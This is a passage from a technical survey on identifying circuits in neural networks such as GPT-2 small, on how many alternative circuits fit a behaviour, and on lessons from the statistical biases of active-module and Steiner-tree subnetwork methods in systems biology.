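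In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to list all the possible circuits. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to compute XOR. When they ran each of its circuits without the rest of the network, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each of these could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

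As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

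These counts overstate how much minimal circuits disagree. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only in unnecessary parts. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR example, 16 circuits pass but only five are subset-minimal. Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the sparsest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

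Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained masks that set omitted edges to zero, with a penalty for selecting edges from circuits already found. For IOI, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the other name, yet the circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Across eight other tasks, the index ranged from 0.051 to 0.110.

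We should expect many solutions, because GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible circuits with 1,000 edges and the test depends only on which of two names is more likely. Chen and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how edge contributions add up, that very different sets of edges can produce nearly the same output.

But their results suggest that the circuits have something in common. When they removed the first IOI circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the shared edges are essential to the second circuit, or edges elsewhere in the model interfere with it. They also found 20 circuits for IOI, and 11 edges appeared in all of them, where we would expect none by chance. These 11 edges alone had an accuracy above 90%.

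Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. This path has an accuracy of 86.7%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%, but they did find accurate circuits after splitting the task by the order in which the names appear.

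The three-edge circuit may not work the way the full model does. Its attention head (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) is one of the negative name movers, which make the right name less likely in the full model. In the small circuit, the head's query and key inputs are zero, so it should attend about equally to every word. It would then suppress the repeated name more than the name that appears once, which is enough to favour the right answer. A very small circuit can therefore be mostly accurate and still misrepresent how the model works.

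Stricter tests narrow the range of circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different random seeds, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when training rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution. So some of the variation between circuits comes from too weak a test, in addition to the sampling noise that resampling reveals. Circuits also vary with the search procedure. Changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer gave circuits that together used 608 edges, of which 174 appeared in every circuit.

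Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, and added a control with tokens sampled according to that frequency. They then used ACDC to find three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

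The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent circuits for the same computation. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

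To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. The tests correctly detected different mechanisms, but they couldn't detect very small differences between bands and didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

The results also show that measured accuracy depends on the unit of evaluation. Some researchers keep all the outgoing edges of every component in a circuit, instead of only the selected ones. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can look faithful because of edges that it doesn't include.

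Unlike Chen and colleagues, Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't deliberately search for circuits with little overlap, so a very different circuit could exist despite the shared core they found. Two circuits with few common edges may still use the same mechanism, because the same information can reach a component by several routes. To tell whether the mechanisms differ, researchers need to swap parts and activations between the circuits as well as compare their edges.

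### Listing alternatives with an exact solver

A penalty on overlap can find alternative circuits, but if it finds none, this doesn't prove that none exist. An exact solver can provide that proof, at least for the score objective, if we forbid each circuit it finds and solve again. If S is the set of edges in a circuit already found, and x(e) is the ILP's variable for edge e, the constraint

Σ x(e) ≤ |S| − 1, with the sum over the edges in S,

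excludes S and any larger circuit that contains it. In the graph with components A and B used in earlier sections, the best two-edge circuit is the route through B, with a score of 1.30. Excluding it leaves the route through A, with a score of only 0.55, so the choice is clear.

In a transformer, this would mostly produce trivial variants. Swapping a single edge in a 300-edge circuit of GPT-2 small can give about 9.7 million different circuits, and many of the valid ones would have almost the same score. A better constraint replaces |S| − 1 with |S|/2, so that each new circuit contains at most half the edges of any earlier one. The Jaccard index between two circuits of equal size is then at most one third.

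We could stop adding circuits to the list when the best remaining score falls below, say, 95% of the optimum. The solver would then have proved that every circuit scoring within 5% of the optimum contains more than half the edges of at least one circuit on the list. A short list would mean that the high-scoring circuits fall into a few groups of similar circuits, while a long list would mean that the scores do little to narrow the choice. We would still need to test each listed circuit on the model.

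The original constraint also works with hitting sets, where the model's behaviour determines which circuits pass. In the example with H, J and K, the solver would first return {H, J} and then {H, K}. No solution remains after excluding both, which proves that every circuit that passes contains one of these pairs.

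## How systems biology extracts connected subnetworks

Biologists search for connected groups of genes that respond together in an experiment, and since 2008 they have been able to find the highest-scoring group exactly. Much of their effort has gone into the scores, because if most genes score above zero, the best group covers a large part of the network. Weak genes should therefore score below zero, but not so far below that the best group can't include a few of them to connect strong ones.

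### Noisy scores on an uncertain network

A typical experiment compares two groups of tissue samples and measures how much RNA the cells make from each gene. The fold change is the ratio between the two groups' average levels. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the gene behaved the same in both groups. If no gene differed between the groups, the p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an excess near 0 is evidence that some genes differ.

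The network contains errors too. Its edges come from many laboratory experiments, some of which report interactions that don't occur in living cells, and many real interactions are still unknown. *Performance Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes* (Arici and Tuncbag, 2021) compared six databases of human protein interactions. The smallest has 35,684 interactions between 6,549 proteins, and the largest has about 1.1 million between 18,536. Four of the databases give each interaction a confidence score, but the scores from two of them have a correlation of only 0.25 on the interactions they share.

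Well-studied proteins also have more recorded interactions. In the largest database, the number of interactions a protein has correlates with the number of publications about it (0.62 on a logarithmic scale). A protein can therefore look like a hub because researchers have studied it more. A transformer's computation graph has none of these errors, because the model's architecture determines every edge.

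### jActiveModules and simulated annealing

Ideker, Ozier and colleagues (2002), in *Discovering regulatory and signalling circuits in molecular interaction networks*, defined the search for active modules and wrote a program for it, now known as jActiveModules. The program converts each gene's p-value into a z-score, which is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and about 3.1 for 0.001. A module A with k genes then has the score

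z(A) = (1/√k) Σ zᵢ, with the sum over the genes in A.

Dividing by √k makes modules of different sizes comparable, because the score of k independent random genes has the same distribution for every k. The program also draws random sets of k genes from the data, ignoring the network. It subtracts the mean score of these sets from the module's score and divides by the standard deviation of their scores.

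This score tends to favour large modules. Suppose a module has 100 genes with an average z-score of 2, so its score before the adjustment is 20. Adding a gene with z-score z changes the score to (200 + z)/√101, which exceeds 20 whenever z is above 1.0. About 16% of genes with no real response would have a z-score that high by chance, so a module with many neighbours can keep growing by adding such genes.

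The program uses simulated annealing to find a high-scoring module. It starts by switching each gene on or off at random. At each step it toggles one gene and recalculates the score of the highest-scoring connected group among the genes that are on. It keeps the change if the score rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−d/T) if the score falls by d, where T is a "temperature" that declines during the run. Early on, the search accepts many changes that lower the score, so it can leave a mediocre module, but by the end it accepts almost none.

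The result depends on how long the search runs. On a yeast network with 4,160 genes and 7,462 interactions, the top score averaged over ten runs was 23.5 with 100,000 steps and 28.9 with ten million. Each of the longer runs took about three hours. The shorter runs therefore fell at least 19% short of the best possible score on average, but their output alone would not show this. The best module had 340 genes, too many to interpret, so Ideker and colleagues searched again within it and found five modules of 3 to 28 genes.

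Many modules included low-scoring genes that connected higher-scoring ones. One was GAL4, which controls several genes that yeast needs to digest the sugar galactose. GAL4's own RNA level hardly changed, but the RNA levels of the genes it controls changed a lot. This is typical of genes that regulate others, since a protein can become more active without the cell making more of it.

Biologists have a good reason to keep weak connectors, because RNA measurements can miss a protein's real role. The argument is weaker for circuits, because patching an edge directly measures its effect on the behaviour. There, it applies mainly to edges whose scores are known to be misleading, such as those with a zero gradient or an active backup.

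### A score tied to an error rate

Dittrich, Klau and colleagues (2008) replaced both parts of this approach in *Identifying functional modules in protein–protein interaction networks*. Their program, heinz, uses a score that is negative for most unresponsive genes and a solver that proves its answer is optimal.

They studied two subtypes of lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, using data from 194 tumours. Each gene had two p-values, one for the difference between the subtypes and one for its association with patients' survival. They wanted genes for which both were small. If both p-values are due to chance alone, the larger one falls below x with probability x², so squaring the larger one gives a valid combined p-value. A gene with p-values of 0.01 and 0.03, for example, gets 0.0009.

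The program then treats the combined p-values as a mixture of noise and signal, with the density

f(x) = λ + (1 − λ)·a·x^(a−1).

Here λ is the share of noise, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the signal values pile up near zero. The program fits both parameters to the data. For the lymphoma data, the best fit was λ = 0.536 and a = 0.276, so the model attributes a little under half of the genes to signal.

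The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of noise among the genes that a cut-off accepts. In this model, the share of all genes that are noise with a p-value below τ is λτ, and the share that are signal below τ is (1 − λ)τ^a. Therefore

FDR(τ) = λτ / (λτ + (1 − λ)τ^a).

The researcher chooses an acceptable FDR, and solving this equation gives the cut-off τ. A gene with p-value x then has the score

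S(x) = (1 − a)(log τ − log x).

Up to a constant, this score is the logarithm of how much more likely x is under signal than under noise. It is positive for p-values below the cut-off and negative for those above it. When all the p-values are random, the best fit has a = 1 and every gene scores zero.

In a chain of three genes, X–Y–Z, X and Z might respond strongly and Y weakly, with no direct link between X and Z. With the lymphoma values of λ and a, an FDR of 5% gives a cut-off of about 0.014, and an FDR of 0.1% gives about 0.00006.

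| Gene | p-value | Score at 5% FDR | Score at 0.1% FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 2.95 |
| Y | 0.1 | −1.42 | −5.38 |
| Z | 0.00001 | 5.25 | 1.28 |
| All three together | | 10.74 | −1.15 |

At 5%, the best module contains all three genes. Y lowers the module's score by 1.42, but including it allows the module to include Z, which adds 5.25. At 0.1%, Y lowers the score by more than Z raises it, so the best module is X alone.

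The score is a version of the penalty form of circuit selection. Each gene in the module contributes (1 − a)·log(1/x) for its evidence, minus a penalty of (1 − a)·log(1/τ) that is the same for every gene. But here the researcher derives the penalty from an error rate instead of setting it by hand.

The FDR applies to all positive-scoring genes in the network, not to the finished module. The module leaves out many of those genes and adds connectors that failed the cut-off. At an FDR of 5%, the share of noise in the module may therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

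### Solving it exactly as a Steiner tree

The maximum-weight connected subgraph problem is to find the connected group of nodes with the highest total score. Dittrich and colleagues solve it by converting it into the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem, for which engineers already had fast software. In that problem, each node has a prize and each edge has a cost, and the goal is to find the tree with the largest total prize minus total cost. For example, a company planning a district heating network must decide which customers are worth the pipes needed to reach them.

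The conversion uses the lowest node score in the network, w′, which is negative. Each node's prize is its score minus w′, so no prize is negative, and each edge has cost −w′. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so the conversion adds −w′ to the total n times and subtracts it n − 1 times. The tree's profit is therefore its original score minus w′. Because w′ is the same for every tree, the best tree in one problem is also the best in the other.

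In the example at 5% FDR, w′ is −1.42. The prizes are 8.33 for X, 0 for Y and 6.67 for Z, and each edge has a cost of 1.42. The whole tree scores 15.00 − 2.84 = 12.16, which is 10.74 + 1.42.

The solver adds connectivity constraints only as needed. It took a median of 182 seconds on 1,000 copies of the 2,034-protein lymphoma network with shuffled scores.

At an FDR of 0.1%, the best lymphoma module had 46 genes and a score of 70.2. Its 37 positive-scoring genes added 102.9, and its nine connectors subtracted 32.8. The positive scores across the whole network sum to 145.4, so the module contained 71% of that total.

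Dittrich and colleagues also used the solver to find the best modules that omit at least half of the optimal module's genes, and the same kind of constraint can be used to list alternative circuits. The next two modules scored 61.5 and 52.5, or 88% and 75% of the optimum, and each shared 23 genes with the optimal module. An alternative that replaces half the genes and loses only 12% of the score suggests that the data don't determine exactly which genes belong in the module.

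### Forests, hubs and uncertain edges

All interactions count equally in heinz, although some are much more certain than others. The prize-collecting Steiner forest method also takes the reliability of edges into account, and it can return several separate trees. Tuncbag, Gosline and colleagues (2016), in *Network-Based Interpretation of Diverse High-Throughput Datasets through the Omics Integrator Software Package*, describe a widely applicable version. Their software, Omics Integrator, finds the forest F that minimizes

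Σ p′(v) + Σ c(e) + ω·κ,

where the first sum is over the nodes outside F and the second is over the edges inside it.

- The first term is the total prize of the nodes left out. A node's prize is p′(v) = β·p(v) − μ·degree(v). Here p(v) measures how strongly the protein responded, and degree(v) is its number of interactions. A larger β brings more responsive proteins into the forest, and a larger μ keeps hubs out.
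- The second term is the cost of the selected edges. An edge costs one minus the estimated probability that the interaction is real, so the forest favours reliable interactions.
- The third term charges ω for each of the κ trees. A small ω allows many separate trees, while a large one encourages the method to join them.

Suppose X has a prize of 2, Z has a prize of 1 and Y has none, and the edges X–Y and Y–Z cost 0.1 and 0.4. With ω = 0.8, a single tree costs 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and two separate trees cost 1.6, so the method joins X and Z through Y. With ω = 0.3, the single tree costs 0.8 and the separate trees cost 0.6, so the method leaves Y out. If Y is a hub with 500 interactions and μ is 0.002, including it costs an extra 1, so the method leaves it out even with ω = 0.8.

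The software adds an artificial root and connects it to the responsive proteins by edges with a penalty of ω. It searches for one tree containing the root, then deletes the root, which leaves separate trees. The search uses a message-passing algorithm, which is fast but doesn't prove its answer is optimal. Another setting, D, limits how far a responsive protein can be from the root.

When Tuncbag and colleagues combined proteins from three unrelated pathways, the method put them all in one tree without a hub penalty and separated the three pathways with one. The right penalty strength, μ, varies. They used 0.009 for that test and 0.002 for a brain cancer network, and β was 5 in one and 150 in the other. *Parallelized multidimensional analytic framework applied to mammary epithelial cells uncovers regulatory principles* set μ to zero because values as small as about 0.0001 left the forest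 empty or nearly empty.

Researchers disagree about whether hubs should be penalized more than other proteins. *The node-weighted Steiner tree approach to identify elements of cancer-related signaling pathways* (Sun, Ma and Halgamuge, 2017) instead penalizes proteins with few interactions, on the assumption that they are less likely to matter in cancer. In its formula, the penalty for a protein with two interactions is 50 times the penalty for one with 100. An exact solver could find the best subnetwork under either rule, but the researcher would still have to choose the rule.

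Tuncbag and colleagues recommend trying different settings, adding random noise to the edges and rerunning the search. The best settings are those that keep the largest share of responsive proteins in the subnetwork when noise is added. This favours stable results, but unlike heinz's cut-off, it can't be interpreted as an error rate. The method is still in use. In *XYomics*, Le Bars, Soudy and Glaab (2026) apply nearly the same objective to find subnetworks that respond differently to disease in men and women.

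### Directed and causal programs

These methods usually ignore the direction of influence, so they treat an edge the same way whether protein A activates protein B or B activates A. Ideker and colleagues already listed adding edge directions as future work, so that modules would follow plausible causal chains.

One workaround is to select the network first and infer the directions of its edges afterwards. *Causal network models of SARS-CoV-2 expression and aging* (Belyaeva, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) used a Steiner tree method to connect genes that respond to both coronavirus infection and ageing. It then applied causal discovery algorithms to the selected network to see whether the targets of existing drugs are upstream of the affected genes. The causal step can consider only proteins that the undirected search selected.

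Other researchers included edge directions in the optimization itself. In 2012, Backes and colleagues published an integer program that finds the highest-scoring subgraph with exactly k genes in which a directed path leads from one gene, the root, to each of the others. The solver chooses the root, which is a candidate for the gene that set off the changes. Like most circuit methods, this program has a fixed size limit, but it has no equivalent of a circuit's output node, so a selected path can end at any gene.

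CARNIVAL, a method from 2019, comes closer to a circuit that runs from input to output. Its network records whether each protein activates or inhibits the next. The method starts from estimates of the activity of the cell's transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off, and can also use a known cause, such as the target of a drug. An integer program then assigns each protein a state of "up", "down" or "unchanged". A protein can be up or down only if it is the starting point or if a selected edge from another changed protein explains its state. The program minimizes the disagreement with the estimated activities plus a penalty for each protein used.

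Suppose a drug inhibits protein A, A activates B, and B inhibits a transcription factor T. The drug lowers A, so B falls and T rises. If the data show that T fell, this path can't explain it, however reliable its edges are, and the program has to find another. The validity constraint on circuits requires a path from input to output but doesn't check whether the effects along the path combine to produce the observed behaviour.

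CORNETO, a framework published in 2025, expresses many of these methods, including CARNIVAL and Steiner trees, as network flow problems. It can analyse several samples together and penalise each edge only once, however many samples use it, so the resulting networks share edges unless the data support a difference. The same penalty could help select circuits for several sets of prompts, where separate searches tend to pick different edges arbitrarily.

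### Exact solvers against heuristics

Sadeghi and Fröhlich (2013), in *Steiner tree methods for optimal sub-network identification*, compared exact and heuristic solvers on a human network with 13,340 proteins and about 397,000 interactions. The task was to connect a given list of proteins using as few edges as possible. Their preferred heuristic starts with one protein from the list and repeatedly adds the shortest path to the nearest listed protein not yet connected. In theory, its tree can have almost twice as many edges as the smallest possible tree.

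In practice the heuristic did much better. Exhaustive search was feasible only on pieces of the network with around 30 proteins. On these pieces, the heuristic's trees were generally not statistically significantly larger than the optimal ones, and it ran about 10,000 times faster than exhaustive search. It did significantly worse in only one setting, with eight proteins that were relatively far apart. But such small pieces leave little room for error, so the test doesn't show that the heuristic would do as well on the whole network.

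On the whole network, they used an exact solver for the prize-collecting problem, with a score of +1 for each protein on the list and −1 for any other. One list was a set of genes that predicts the course of breast cancer, 38 of which were in the network. The heuristic connected all 38 by adding 26 other proteins, for a score of 38 − 26 = 12. The exact solution included only 28 of the 38 and added 12 others, for a score of 28 − 12 = 16. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the heuristic had to include the whole list. For a longer list, with 170 genes in the network, they stopped the exact solver after a week without a result.

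Later software finds exact solutions much faster in some cases. *Functional module detection through integration of single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Klimm, Toledo and colleagues, 2020) used heinz's score to find modules in different groups of liver cells. A newer solver found every optimum in under 10 seconds. The network contained only proteins with expression data, at most 6,983.

| Source | Proteins or genes in the network | Method | Time |
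|---|---|---|---|
| Ideker and colleagues | 4,160 | Simulated annealing, ten million steps | About 3 hours |
| Dittrich and colleagues | 2,034 | Exact | 182 seconds (median) |
| Sadeghi and Fröhlich | 13,340 | Exact, 170 listed genes | Stopped after a week |
| Sun and colleagues | 16,843 | Heuristic | 0.05 seconds |
| Klimm and colleagues | At most 6,983 | Exact | Under 10 seconds |

The times come from different computers, solvers and problems, so network size alone doesn't explain the differences. Scores of +1 and −1 produce many ties, which may be one reason the solver took so long on the list of 170 genes. Scores based on p-values vary much more, so the solver can rule out most alternatives sooner. Attribution scores also vary widely, so exact circuit selection may benefit in the same way.

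Dittrich and colleagues tested how accurately heinz and jActiveModules recover a known module. They chose a connected group of 46 genes and gave them p-values below 0.001, and gave all other genes random p-values. With the FDR set between 30% and 70%, heinz often recovered more than 80% of the group, and more than 80% of the genes it returned belonged to the group. jActiveModules returned 865 genes on average, of which about 5% belonged to the group. Searching again within those results gave modules of 11 to 36 genes, which contained between 23% and 71% of the group.

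The difference is large, but the two programs use different scores as well as different solvers. jActiveModules might have done just as badly with an exact solver, since its score favours large modules. Measuring how much the exact solver helps would require running simulated annealing on heinz's score, and Dittrich and colleagues don't report such a test.

Arici and Tuncbag tested reconstruction methods on 28 signalling pathways from a curated database, hiding a fifth of each pathway's proteins at a time and trying to rebuild the pathway from the rest. Joining all the shortest paths between the known proteins recovered the most true interactions but also added the most false ones. The Steiner forest method had the best balance between the two, recovering about 65% of the true interactions. It did better than two methods that spread a signal outwards from the known proteins.

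All the methods also tended to do worse on the network from the largest database, probably because it contains more false or irrelevant interactions. The results favour the Steiner forest objective over the alternative objectives, but the study did not compare better and worse solutions of the same objective. So these studies show that exact solvers can improve the score and are often fast enough to use, but not that improving the score recovers more of the true pathway.

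### What a calibrated cut-off for circuits would require

With heinz, the researcher chooses an error rate, and the module's size follows from that rate and the data. In most circuit methods, the researcher instead chooses the number of edges, without knowing how many of them were selected by chance. For example, keeping 1% of GPT-2 small's edges gives a circuit of about 325 edges, even if the behaviour depends on only 30 edges or on 3,000.

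An FDR setting is meaningful only if the p-values are valid. Klimm and colleagues compared modules from seven groups of liver cells at an FDR of 10⁻²⁷, which can't be a realistic error rate in a network of fewer than 7,000 proteins. In effect, they used the setting to control module size, but the modules still ranged from 1 to 253 proteins. For one group, the module grew from one protein to nine when they raised the FDR from below 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻²⁵.

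Such extreme settings were necessary because some p-values were as low as 10⁻⁶³. The p-values were probably this low for two reasons. First, the test treated each cell as an independent observation, although the cells came from only ten donors, and Le Bars and colleagues warn that cells from the same person are not independent replicates. Second, the researchers used the same RNA measurements to sort the cells into groups and then to test for differences between the groups, which makes small p-values likely even without a real difference.

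Edge scores could go wrong in similar ways. Prompts built from one template with different names resemble cells from one donor, so a p-value that treats them as independent would be too small. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts would estimate the uncertainty more accurately.

Large samples cause another problem, because almost every edge in a model has some effect. Suppose corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across prompts. With 100 independent prompts, the average is one standard error from zero and looks like noise. With 10,000 prompts, it is ten standard errors away and the p-value is around 10⁻²³, even though the edge is no more important. It is therefore more useful to test whether an edge's effect exceeds some minimum, such as 0.01 logits, than whether it differs from zero.

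Even valid p-values for EAP scores would not account for approximation error. But unlike biologists, circuit researchers can correct this error for any single edge by patching it and measuring its true effect.

A researcher could sort the edges into ten bands by EAP score, patch 100 randomly chosen edges from each band on 1,000 new prompts, and count how many fall short of the minimum effect. For GPT-2 small, this would take a million patched runs, compared with 32 million for all the edges. If 30 of the 100 edges in a band fell short, the estimated error rate for that band would be 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. The researcher could then place the cut-off where the error rate among all higher-scoring edges reaches, say, 5%, and give negative scores to the edges below it. An integer program would include an edge with a negative score only if it connected edges whose positive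 scores outweighed it, and the size limit would be optional.

Adding up such scores still assumes that the evidence for each edge is independent of the evidence for the others. This is doubtful both in biology, where genes that interact tend to change together, and in EAP, where all the edges into a component share the same gradient. If that gradient is wrong, every edge into the component can score too high, and the solver may select them all.

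## What tests of biological subnetworks found

A search for an active module returns a module even when the scores are pure noise. To test whether their results are meaningful, biologists have rerun the searches on shuffled scores and on networks with rearranged edges. Many popular methods did badly in these tests, and some of the causes also apply to circuits. But circuit researchers have better ways to detect the problem because they can rerun the model.

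### The best of many noisy candidates

Suppose ten genes don't respond to a disease at all, so each z-score is only random noise. The highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 on average. With 1,000 such genes, the highest will average 3.24. If we measured the top-scoring gene again in a new experiment, its expected score would be zero.

A module search has this problem on a much larger scale, since a network has far more connected groups than genes. *Integrative network analysis highlights biological processes underlying GLP-1 stimulated insulin secretion* (2018) gives the usual rule for jActiveModules that a module is significant if it scores above 3. This rule makes sense for a module chosen in advance, but not for the highest-scoring module found by a search. A single gene counts as a module of size one, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 random genes will usually pass.

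The score also favors large modules, because adding a gene raises a module's score whenever the gene's z-score is above about half the module's average. If we ignore connectivity, the highest-scoring set among 10,000 genes with random z-scores contains every gene with a z-score above 0.61. This set has about 2,700 genes and a combined score of about 64. The adjustment in jActiveModules doesn't correct this, because it compares a module chosen for its high score with randomly chosen sets of the same size.

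Attribution scores have the same bias. Suppose no edge in GPT-2 small had any effect on IOI, and each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001 logits. The scores of the top 325 edges, or 1% of the graph, would still add up to about 0.87 logits, nearly a quarter of the model's logit difference. Real errors vary in size between edges and are not independent, but selection still tends to favour edges whose errors are positive.

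The remedy is to score the selected edges again on new prompts, which takes seconds. A biologist would need tissue from new patients.

### Why the best module is too large

In 2018, Nikolayeva and colleagues found that many programs return large modules because of a statistical bias in the score, but they had no simple correction. Reyna, Chitra and colleagues measured the bias in a simulation in *NetMix* (2020). In a network of 10,000 genes, they drew the z-scores of a connected module of 500 genes from a normal distribution with a higher mean than that of the other genes. jActiveModules returned 2,505 genes, about five times the size of the module.

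A better search algorithm would not have fixed this. Reyna and colleagues also computed the best-scoring module exactly, by solving a modified version of heinz's integer program once for every possible module size. They showed that maximizing the jActiveModules score amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, and that this estimate is biased towards large modules.

Chitra, Ding and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying and Reducing Bias in Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured Anomalies* that this depends on how many of the allowed sets contain the whole true module. If few do, noise is unlikely to make one of the larger sets look better than the true module. For example, a search for an unusual period in a time series of 900 points has only about 405,000 possible intervals. Chitra and colleagues prove that when the number of sets containing the true module grows more slowly than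 exponentially, the relative error in size disappears as the dataset grows, provided that the search reliably finds the true members.

Chitra and colleagues prove that the bias never disappears when any set of genes is allowed. Connected subgraphs are an intermediate case. If every node has at least three neighbours, the number of connected sets around a module grows exponentially, and they conjecture that the bias then persists. In their simulations with 900 data points, 45 of them in the module, the best-scoring connected subgraph was too large when the signal was weak.

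The same maximum score is nearly the best possible test of whether a network contains any module. It can therefore be good evidence that something in the network is responding, even when the highest-scoring subnetwork is a poor list of the genes involved.

NetMix corrects the size by estimating it before looking at the network. It fits the z-scores to a mixture of two normal distributions, one for background genes and one for responsive genes:

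z ~ (1 − α)·N(0, 1) + α·N(μ, 1),

where α is the share of responsive genes and μ is their average z-score. The mixture also gives each gene a probability of being responsive. NetMix then looks for the connected module with αn of the n genes that has the highest total probability. Chitra and colleagues prove that a mixture-based estimate of this kind has no bias in size for large datasets, whichever sets are allowed.

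A method can select the right number of genes and still select many wrong ones. Suppose the 500 genes in the hidden module have z-scores centred on 2 and the other 9,500 have z-scores centred on 0. Only about 260 of the 500 highest-scoring genes would belong to the module, so identifying the rest of it requires information from the network.

Reyna and colleagues also criticize heinz because most settings of its false discovery rate give a module of the wrong size. They found that published studies used settings from 10⁻²⁵ to 0.5, and they compare adjusting this setting to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

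Another correction repeats the search on shuffled scores. *scGWAS* (2022), a method for linking genetic traits to cell types, repeatedly shuffles the scores among the genes and runs the same search, until it has at least 1,000 random modules of each size. From each real module's score, it then subtracts the mean score of the random modules of the same size, and it divides the result by their standard deviation. Unlike the random sets in jActiveModules, these random modules were selected by a search, as the real modules were.

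Circuit researchers usually fix the number of edges, so this bias can't make their circuits larger, but it could if they chose the size with a penalty or an error rate. Requiring the circuit to be valid would not help much, because adding a few hundred connecting edges is enough to make any selection in GPT-2 small valid.

### Shuffled scores

Biologists often judge a module by the functions of its genes. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a catalogue that labels genes with terms such as "DNA repair". If a term is much more common in the module than in the whole network, they take this as a sign that the process it names matters in the experiment.

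Levi, Elkon and Shamir (2021) tested in *DOMINO* whether these terms depend on the experiment. They ran six popular programs on ten gene expression datasets and ten datasets from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which look for genetic variants linked to a disease or trait. They then shuffled the scores among the genes, usually 5,000 times, and reran the analysis after each shuffle. A term counted as validated only if its enrichment in the real data exceeded at least 95% of the values from shuffled data.

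| Method | Terms validated, gene expression | Terms validated, GWAS |
|---|---|---|
| jActiveModules, greedy search | 5% | 15% |
| jActiveModules, simulated annealing | 24% | 5% |
| KeyPathwayMiner | 15% | 13% |
| BioNet | 40% | 30% |
| HotNet2 | 42% | 8% |
| NetBox | 72% | 69% |
| DOMINO | 89% | 84% |

About 95% of the apparently significant terms from greedy jActiveModules on gene expression data failed the test. BioNet, the software package that includes heinz, did better, but most of its terms also failed. BioNet can use either an exact solver or a fast heuristic, so we can't tell from its result whether exact solutions help.

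Part of the reason is that neighbouring genes tend to have similar functions, so almost any connected group will be enriched for some function. When Levi and colleagues looked for modules using only the network, with no experimental scores, they found enrichment for 2,450 of 6,573 GO terms. But these terms failed the shuffling test no more often than others, so discarding them would not solve the problem.

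DOMINO, designed by Levi and colleagues, first divides the network into densely connected parts. It keeps the parts with unusually many responsive genes, uses a Steiner tree method to find the most active region in each, and then applies a strict significance test to every candidate module. Other programs also use Steiner trees, so the tests before and after that step probably account for much of DOMINO's advantage. Levi and colleagues also designed the main criterion, which favours DOMINO, but NetBox did well too.

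The direct equivalent for circuits is to shuffle the attribution scores among the edges and select again. This test is too easy to pass, because a circuit selected from shuffled scores fails when it is run. Biologists need the test because they have no equivalent of faithfulness.

The test would be more useful for descriptions of a circuit's parts. A label such as "name mover" works much like a GO term, and a motivated reader might find a plausible label for many heads in a shuffled circuit. Researchers could label the heads of real and shuffled circuits without knowing which are which, then compare how many labels from each group hold up in further experiments.

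### Rearranged networks and hubs

Shuffling scores tests whether a module depends on the experiment. To test whether it depends on the network, biologists can keep the scores and rearrange the edges. A common method replaces two edges, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B. Repeating this many times randomises each protein's neighbours but preserves its degree (its number of interactions).

In *On the limits of active module identification* (2021), Lazareva and colleagues compared modules from real networks with modules from random networks that had the same node degrees. Of the methods they tested, only DOMINO found more biologically meaningful modules on the real networks than on the random ones. They conclude that the methods mostly respond to degree. This would explain why the modules still look convincing. Researchers have studied many hub proteins closely because of their role in disease, so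 a method that favours hubs will find disease genes without using information about which proteins interact.

This independent result makes DOMINO's advantage more credible. It also means that the usual comparison with random gene sets is too weak, since hubs can beat random genes for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *Network-Assisted Investigation of Combined Causal Signals from Genome-Wide Association Studies in Schizophrenia* (2012) had already used a fairer comparison, with random sets that match the real module's pattern of biases, such as the number of hubs.

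Chitra, Park and Raphael (2022) argue in *NetMix2* that requiring connectivity excludes few sets of genes. Most pairs of proteins in current networks are only a few steps apart, so most sets of genes are almost connected. In their simulations, methods that looked for a connected module did not do much better than methods that ignored the network, even though the hidden module was connected. They recommend comparing any new method with two simple baselines, one that uses only the scores and one that uses only the network.

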